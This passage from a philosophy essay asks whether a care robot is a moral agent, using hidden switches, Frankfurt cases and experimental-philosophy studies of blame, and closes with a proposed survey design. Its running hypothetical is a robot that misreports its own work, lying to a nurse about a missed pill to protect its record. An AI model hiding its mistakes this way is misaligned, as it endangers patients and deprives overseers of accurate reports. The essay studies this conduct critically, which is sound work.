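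| Discovery | Chance if the robot weighs reasons | Chance if it doesn't | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop switch | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Obedience switch | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Standby device that never intervened | 12% | 10% | 55% |
| Display switch, with routine work going on as before | 20% | 60% | 25% |

The obedience switch raises their confidence because it suggests that the robot might refuse orders. The standby device raises it less, since a manufacturer might also add one in case a crude program makes random errors. Someone who thinks manufacturers add obedience switches to everything to reassure buyers should put the same figure in both columns and stay at 50 per cent. The display switch lowers confidence most because a company that wanted to fake deliberation would probably build the display separately from the system that controls the robot.

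The household's confidence rose from 5 to 50 per cent because the year's conduct seemed nineteen times as likely to come from a robot that weighs reasons as from one that doesn't. But if an employee chose all of that conduct, it was equally likely either way, so it is no evidence about the robot and their confidence should fall back to 5 per cent. It might fall further, since a robot that could weigh reasons would hardly need an employee to do it. Still, the discovery mainly removes the evidence they had, and doesn't prove that the robot can't think.

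The household can also regain confidence. Suppose the technician finds the display switch, then tests the robot with the display off on cases where reasons conflict, and the robot handles them well. If a robot that weighs reasons would handle them well 90 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 30 per cent of the time, the result triples the odds that this robot weighs reasons and brings the household back to 50 per cent.

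### Capacities that need no feelings

Weighing reasons is only part of what moral agency requires. Himma thinks a moral agent must also be conscious. If that is right, a zombie isn't a moral agent. But according to Danaher, nobody could ever confirm that something is a zombie, in which case no test could settle whether a machine is a moral agent.

Semler (2025) offers a way out by arguing that a moral agent needn't be conscious. Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, many of which have no particular feel. Someone who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything.

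Semler argues that a being could grasp even moral concepts, such as what is wrong with hurting people, without ever having been hurt, although this may seem impossible. It could know everything about pain except how it feels, including that people want to avoid it, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what they do. In her view, that is enough to know what one ought to do about it. She compares this being to a blind woman who has the concept of red and can work out why people associate it with anger, although she has never seen it.

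Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities involved in moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, reason from the reasons to the verdict and back, and do the same in a similar but not identical case. The technician could test the care robot for these abilities. If the robot explains that a false report is dangerous because the nurse uses it to decide on the next dose, the technician could ask whether it may tell the patient's daughter that her mother ate lunch when she didn't. A robot that has only memorised a sentence about medicine will have trouble answering.

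If Semler is right, behaviour is better evidence of moral agency than of moral status. A robot might show every outward sign of pain and feel nothing, but the abilities on Hills's list are largely a matter of what one can do. So the household could find good evidence that the robot understood why lying was wrong without knowing whether it felt anything.

Himma's worry about blaming something that can't feel shame still has some force when it comes to accountability, and Semler concedes that praise meant to make someone happy would be out of place with an unconscious agent. The nurse might still be right to call the lie wrong and demand an explanation, but it would be pointless for her to try to make the robot feel bad.

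### Two robots that always behave alike

Both sides can accept the points made so far about how a mechanism serves as evidence of agency, but they may still disagree about whether the mechanism is part of what makes something an agent. To find out whether they do, we need a case in which everyone already knows all the relevant facts.

Suppose the manufacturer sells two models. The deliberating robot weighs reasons and acts on the result. To make the recorded robot, engineers ran a copy of the deliberating robot's program through every possible year in a household and recorded what it did. No storage would be big enough for this, but we can ignore that. In October, the recorded robot finds the entry that matches everything that has happened to it so far and plays it.

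Both robots return the purse and say the patient must have been worried. Both lie about a missed vitamin but would admit to missing a heart drug. Both can explain why lying to the nurse is dangerous. The technician has opened both and told the household exactly how they work.

Someone who cares about the mechanism only because it helps to predict behaviour must judge the two lies alike, since there is nothing left to predict. Danaher's reply about the sea slug suggests he would at least give the two robots the same moral status. Someone who thinks weighing reasons is part of agency will say that only the deliberating robot lied.

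Floridi's levels of abstraction can't separate the robot that weighs reasons from the one that plays back answers if adaptability is the only test. At the level the household observes, both robots seem to learn from experience, so both count as agents. At the level of the full code, neither robot is an agent because both follow fixed rules.

The argument for treating the two robots differently is that attribution is supposed to show something about the agent. In the deliberating robot, the priority it gives to its record explains both its lie about the vitamin and its honesty about the heart drug. If the technician changed that priority, the robot would behave differently in hundreds of situations. The recorded robot's lie came from one entry among an enormous number, none of which depends on any other, so the technician could rewrite the entry for that October afternoon and change nothing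 else. "Deceitful" could describe nothing in this robot except the list of things it will do.

A behaviourist can answer that when we call a man deceitful, we only ever mean that he can be relied on to deceive people in certain circumstances. We would still call him deceitful if neuroscientists found that his lies had no common source. This answer would be good enough if the household were choosing a robot for another patient, because both robots will mislead the nurse in the same situations and the household should be equally wary of both.

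But the nurse is angry because she thinks the robot knew that its report might matter to the patient and put its own record first. Her anger is about what the robot did, not a prediction of what it will do. She is right about the deliberating robot, if it is a moral agent at all. The recorded robot never weighed the patient's safety against anything. The copy did that, in a laboratory, about an imaginary patient. So the mechanism would matter to attribution even if both robots always behaved identically.

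This doesn't mean that a robot has to deliberate at the moment it acts. Someone who decided years ago always to report her mistakes, and now does so without thinking, still deserves credit. Suppose the robot had worked through thousands of possible situations itself, stored its decisions, and looked one up when the nurse arrived. At that moment it would be doing just what the recorded robot does, but the lie would be its own because it had made the stored decision itself.

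## How do people's judgements change when they learn how an agent works?

Much of the argument about hidden controls relies on intuitions about imaginary people. Frankfurt expects us to blame Jones even though Black was standing by, and Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum once neuroscientists have altered his brain. Psychologists and philosophers have presented stories like these to people with no stake in the dispute, changing one detail at a time to see what affects their answers. Most of the stories are about humans, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a household would judge a robot.

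### Learning about a device that made no difference

In 2011 Miller and Feltz tested a story much like Mele and Robb's case of Bob. Mr Green secretly has a device put in the brain of a security guard, Mr Jones. At midnight the device will send out impulses to make Jones decide to steal a car. Jones decides to steal it on his own at midnight, so the impulses have no effect.

Cova reports that participants tended to hold Jones responsible whether or not they thought he could have done otherwise. Cova then gave the same story to 200 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 179 who agreed that Jones could not have avoided the theft. Of these, 163 (91 per cent) said he was morally responsible for it.

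People might have judged Jones responsible by Frankfurt's own method, imagining the story without Mr Green and noticing that Jones does the same thing, but 86 of the 97 people who said they had not made this comparison still held him responsible. The most common reasons people gave were that Jones had made a choice, acted on his own, or not been forced.

Jones's device does more than the care robot's standby device, which never sent any impulses. If people blame Jones, they would probably also blame a human carer who had an idle device in her head and lied for her own reasons.

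The device may have affected people's judgements in ways that Cova's study couldn't detect. He asked a yes-or-no question, which wouldn't show whether people held Jones responsible but slightly less so than an ordinary thief, and nobody read a version without the device. His participants also knew about the device before they made any judgement, whereas the nurse had been angry with the robot for some time before the technician opened the casing.

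### Learning that somebody else planned the act

In Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality* (2015), a government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal its food and kill innocent people. One group of participants read that the government did this on purpose to provoke such an attack, while the other read that it was an accident. In both versions, the workers knew nothing of any plan.

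The 78 participants rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the attack, so people blamed the workers less because of the government's intentions.

The two versions differ in more than the government's intention, since it would be strange for a government to burn its own food stores by mistake. Phillips and Shaw therefore ran a second study with 334 people, in which the government always plots an attack on a village called Shaki. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 if they attacked Shaki and 4.27 if they attacked a different village, Nobi. The difference is only about a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers, and a study of this size would detect an effect that small only about half the time. However, later studies with other stories also found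 the main result.

In the later studies, how strongly people agreed that the government had *made* the workers attack accounted for the lower blame on the workers, while how badly they thought of the government did not. This is a statistical association, so it can't prove that people thought about causation before blame. Blame for the government was also almost the same whichever village the workers attacked. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that people have a fixed amount of blame to hand out and a wicked government uses up more of it.

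Suppose engineers trained the care robot to hide missed pills, and it hid one. These results suggest that people would blame it a little less than if it had learned the habit by accident. They might also blame it less than if the engineers had planned for it to hide broken crockery and it had hidden a missed pill instead. The engineers' intention is an odd reason to blame the robot less, since the robot's own reasons for lying could be the same in every case. The small effect fits the views on which a manipulator's intention excuses the agent, but it doesn't explain why that intention should matter.

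### Bypassing someone's reasoning

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to find out which part of manipulation leads people to excuse the person manipulated. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather do that than be scalded.

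Participants rated each character's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings into one score out of 7. Across all six stories, the person in the businessman's position scored 5.74 when an animal or object had started the events and 3.52 when a manipulator had.

The other experiments added one feature of manipulation at a time. The businessman's score did not reliably change depending on whether the tourist was a human being, dropped the nut on purpose, or foresaw the nut's effect on the businessman. Three other features did affect the score. The table gives the scores for the versions in which the businessman meant to kill Cedric.

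| What the tourist does | Businessman's score without this feature | Businessman's score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends the businessman to jump up, but not Cedric's death | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends Cedric's death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also uses a drug that bypasses the businessman's own reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

In both versions in the last row, the tourist wants Cedric dead. Without the drug, the tourist drops a nut because he knows how the businessman will respond to hot coffee. With the drug, he gives the businessman a desire that did not come from the businessman's own thinking. Only the drug pushed the average below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

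Murray and Lombrozo also noticed that the tourist's score tended to fall when the businessman intended the death. The businessman can't have influenced what the tourist had already done, so the drop can't be a response to manipulation. People seem to hold someone less responsible when anyone else in the story wanted the same result. Only the drug affected the businessman's score much more than the businessman's intentions affected the tourist's.

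If people treat robots the same way, the nurse might be slightly less angry with the robot after learning that a relative had also wanted her deceived. That seems hard to justify, since the relative's wishes did not reduce the robot's part in the lie. She would have a better reason to be less angry if an employee had pressed a button that gave the robot a new priority just as she arrived.

Murray and Lombrozo excluded a further 121 to 202 people from each experiment, mostly for failing simple comprehension questions or giving incomplete answers, so these numbers reflect the judgements of careful readers. Some of their stories included robots, but the robots only triggered events unintentionally, so participants never rated a robot that had decided to do something.

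In an earlier study, Chandra Sripada found that people attributed less free will and responsibility to a killer when an evil scientist had manipulated him than when the scientist had planned to but never did. In another, Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases and found that people excused a man less if a brain tumour had "manipulated" him than if a person had. An obedience switch that nobody pressed resembles the scientist's abandoned plan, so Sripada's result suggests that people would excuse the robot much less for having the switch than for being controlled by it.

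### Learning that the cause was in the brain

In a study by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007), participants read about beings whose decisions were completely caused by earlier events. Some versions described the causes as the beings' thoughts, desires and plans, and others as chemical reactions and neural processes in their brains. Participants were more willing to call the beings free and responsible when the causes were described as thoughts, desires and plans.

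Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, had already offered an explanation. He thinks most people accept that a decision has causes as long as the person's own deliberation is one of them, and that talk of chemicals alarms them because it suggests that the chemicals, rather than the deliberation, produced the decision.

Nahmias found that few students treated human choices as an exception to the ordinary laws of cause and effect. He asked 99 students to imagine the universe starting again and again from the same conditions with the same laws. They then said whether lightning would hit the same tree every time, and whether a woman would decide to steal the same necklace every time. For the lightning, 42 said yes and 49 said no. For the theft, 36 said yes and 55 said no. Only nine students thought that the lightning would be the same every time but human choices would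 not. Learning that a robot's choices have physical causes therefore needn't lead people to put it in a separate class from humans.

*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* describes an experiment in which people read a detailed account of a brain scanner that predicts everything a person will decide. Most did not say that the machine was impossible to build or that it would rule out free will, as some writers would expect. Murray and Lombrozo cite related work by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter showing that people distinguish perfect prediction from manipulation. The standby device spent the year predicting what the robot would do, so these findings are another reason to expect people to tolerate it until it intervenes.

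People's general opinions about free will may have little effect on how they judge a particular agent. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) changed participants' beliefs about whether free will exists and found no effect on their moral judgements. Changing a particular agent's apparent capacity to choose did strongly affect those judgements. For the technician's discovery to affect the nurse's anger, then, she probably needs a view only about what this robot was able to do in October, not about machines in general.

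### Judges who learn about a gene

Ordinary participants lose nothing if they answer carelessly, so professionals might respond differently. In *The double-edged sword* (2012), Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery asked 181 American state trial judges to sentence an imaginary offender with psychopathy, a condition marked by a lack of empathy and remorse. All the judges read expert testimony giving this diagnosis, and some also read a biological explanation of it based on MAOA, a gene that affects brain chemistry.

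An explanation of what caused an offender's behaviour could make him seem less to blame or more dangerous to a judge. In one study, judges gave an average sentence of 13.93 years without the explanation and 12.83 years with it, a reduction of about 8 per cent. The share who listed any mitigating factor rose from 29.7 to 47.8 per cent.

*Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) reports that when other researchers repeated the study with German judges, the genetic explanation lowered the judges' ratings of the offender's legal responsibility but did not change the average prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the genetic evidence, 23 per cent of the judges ordered him into a psychiatric hospital against his will, compared with 6 per cent otherwise.

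Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues tested 317 German law students with three versions of a manslaughter case. The students rated the defendant less legally responsible when they read a biological explanation of his psychopathy. But the explanation did not significantly change the sentence or the type of custody they chose.

In *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019) let people separately choose a prison term and a period of involuntary hospital treatment. Evidence of a brain disorder led to shorter prison terms and longer hospital stays. A single question about punishment would have hidden these opposing effects.

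The effect on sentences is unreliable. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review of such research, lists mock trials in which brain evidence did not change the sentence, including one with 825 participants. Critics of the study by Aspinwall and colleagues also say that its instructions ruled out rehabilitation, which may have made the judges think more about future danger. The science behind the explanation was also weak, since a later review of many studies found no consistent link between MAOA and violence.

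The offender's gene supposedly contributed to the crime, so it resembles a robot's factory setting more than a hidden switch. But the hospital results suggest that after any discovery about how its robot works, a household might become less angry with the robot and also quicker to use the obedience switch. In Strawson's terms, this would be a move from resentment to the objective attitude. The household would blame the robot less, but if the robot has moral status, it might be worse off than before.

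### Judging a robot while somebody hides behind it

Researchers who study robots have often controlled them secretly, because robots that could hold a conversation were very hard to build. In 2012 Peter Kahn and colleagues had students play a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which an unseen person controlled. The robot wrongly told the students they had not done well enough to win a cash prize. In interviews afterwards, most of the students held the robot accountable to some degree. They blamed it less than they would a person, but more than they would a vending machine.

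These students were in the nurse's position before the technician arrived. They blamed a robot for what it told them, without knowing that a person had chosen its words. The interviews show how readily people do this, but the researchers were studying reactions to a robot that seemed independent, not to the discovery of its operator. To study the discovery, they would have had to reveal the operator during the interview and then repeat their questions. The students would also have had to reconsider what they were complaining about, because the researchers had planned the robot's apparent mistake.

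In other experiments, people knew from the start how independent a robot was. Kim and Hinds reported in 2006 that people gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and the blame. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan later found that people blamed robots more when they read that the robots were autonomous. This is some evidence that learning about an operator would lead the household to blame the robot less. But the people in these experiments had this information before they judged the robot, while the household would be revising a judgement it had already made.

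People may find it hard to give up their first judgement completely. Psychologists use the term *correspondence bias* for the habit of explaining what people do by their character and overlooking the pressure they were under. People show the same bias towards robots, inferring a robot's attitudes from its behaviour even when someone forced that behaviour. The nurse might therefore still think of the robot as a liar after she learns that an employee told the lie. If she does, she has reason to distrust her own feelings, which are not evidence that the lie was the robot's.

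The nurse's first reaction to the lie therefore looks ordinary. These studies don't show whether discovering a control would change that reaction, or which control would.

### Do these reactions tell us who is responsible?

Manipulation arguments use as evidence the intuition that a manipulated person, such as Plum, isn't responsible. Murray and Lombrozo, following Sripada, say that if these arguments rely on ordinary intuitions, we need to know what triggers them. They conclude that manipulation arguments face a serious problem, because people tend to deny that a manipulated person is responsible only when someone has bypassed his reasoning, and determinism by itself doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. The intuition therefore depends on a feature of the manipulation cases that ordinary life lacks.

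Nahmias makes the more modest claim that surveys can show which side has more to explain, though he doesn't think they can settle who is responsible. He adds that philosophers who consider surveys irrelevant should stop making claims about what ordinary people find obvious. This seems fair. Blaming is also something people do together, and a theory that implies nearly everyone blames the wrong people needs to explain convincingly how they went wrong.

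As Murray and Lombrozo explain, Murray and Nahmias argued in 2014 that most people see determinism as a threat to responsibility only when they confuse a person's wishes and decisions being *caused* with their being *bypassed*. Suppose earlier events made it certain that Jones would steal a car, by making him want it and decide to take it. He still would not have stolen it if he hadn't wanted it. Someone who hears "completely caused" and concludes that his wishes had no effect has misunderstood the story, so her judgement that he isn't responsible is about a different case.

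Critics think this explanation may reverse cause and effect. People may first decide that nobody in a deterministic world is free, and then express this by agreeing that decisions in such a world make no difference. The survey questions may also be worded so that someone who understands determinism could agree with them, in which case agreement wouldn't be a sign of confusion.

Researchers still disagree about whether most people think determinism rules out free will. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* lists studies suggesting that they do and others suggesting that they don't. In a May 2025 comment on *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, Sam Murray reported that participants tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism. Participants' judgements about a story are weak evidence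 for either side if they contradict themselves about what it says.

People can easily fall into the same confusion about a robot. If the robot weighs reasons at all, it does so through its code, but someone who looks at the technician's screen and says "so it was only the code" may think the robot's weighing of reasons had nothing to do with the lie. Finding the code that put its record ahead of a vitamin pill would be like finding the brain activity behind a person's selfish decision. By contrast, someone who withdraws blame because an employee's button gave the robot a new priority, or because an obedience switch stopped it from choosing, is responding to something that did bypass its reasoning.

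People who take the display switch as proof that the robot never weighed reasons would also excuse it too quickly.

The sympathy for the workers in Phillips and Shaw's story may come from a different mistake. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people judge responsibility partly by how firmly an outcome depends on someone. A person with a plan will look for another route if the first one fails, so the outcome depends more on him and less on everyone else. On this account, Mr Green's device should make people hold Jones a little less responsible, since the car would have gone missing whatever Jones decided. Cova asked a yes-or-no question, so we can't tell from the answers whether it does. If it does, Frankfurt would say that people are counting something that played no part in the theft.

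The household cannot learn from any survey whether its robot is a moral agent, because participants know only what they read in the story. An experimenter who writes that the robot weighed its reasons has already answered the question the technician is trying to investigate.

### An experiment on the hidden switch

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, compares people's judgements of the same conduct by a machine before and after they learn about its concealed switch. Such a study would not be hard to run.

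Participants would read about the care robot's year, including the purse and the missed pill, and rate what the robot did. They would then learn one more fact, chosen at random, and rate the same conduct again. The predictions in the table are guesses based on the studies of human beings.

| What participants learn | Likely change in blame for the lie |
|---|---|
| The casing contains a spare battery that nobody knew about | None |
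| It contains a stop switch that nobody pressed | Little or none |
| It contains an obedience switch that nobody pressed | Little, unless people assume that somebody used it |
| A standby device would have forced the lie but never intervened | Little, or a small fall because the lie would have happened anyway |
| An employee chose the lie | A large fall |
| A display switch removes the robot's pauses and stated reasons but not its conduct | A moderate fall |

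The battery serves as a control because any hidden part might make people distrust the robot, and because some people change their answers merely because they are asked twice. Other people will stick to their first answer to look consistent, which would make every discovery seem less important than it is. So half the participants should learn the extra fact at the start and rate the robot only once. If they blame it much less than people who learned the same fact later, the later group's first judgement is keeping them from changing their ratings as much as they otherwise would.

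Participants should answer several questions, because a single question about blame would combine judgements that the household needs to keep separate. They should rate from 1 to 7 whether the lie was wrong, whether it was the robot's own, whether it shows what the robot is like, whether the robot deserves blame, and whether the robot owes the nurse an explanation. They should answer matching questions about gratitude for the purse. They should also be asked separately how much to blame the manufacturer, whether pressing an obedience switch would wrong the robot, and whether the household should press one from now on. The hospital studies suggest that blame could fall while the wish to control the robot rises.

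The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a common rule is:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (difference between the averages ÷ spread of the answers)²

The two villages in Phillips and Shaw's second study differed by 0.22 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 330 people in each group. Testing six facts, each learned either early or late, would require twelve groups, or about 4,000 people. A smaller study could keep only the battery, the unused obedience switch and the employee. A larger one could add a human carer with a similar device in her brain, to test whether people judge robots by a different standard.

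Participants should also say whether the obedience switch played any part in the lie, and whether the robot would have told the nurse the truth if the missed pill had been a heart drug. Researchers usually discard the answers of people who misread the story, but here they should report them too, because people may excuse the robot for different reasons. Some may mistakenly think that somebody pressed the switch, and could change their minds when they reread the story. Rereading won't change the judgement of those who know that nobody pressed it and still excuse the robot, because they disagree with Frankfurt.
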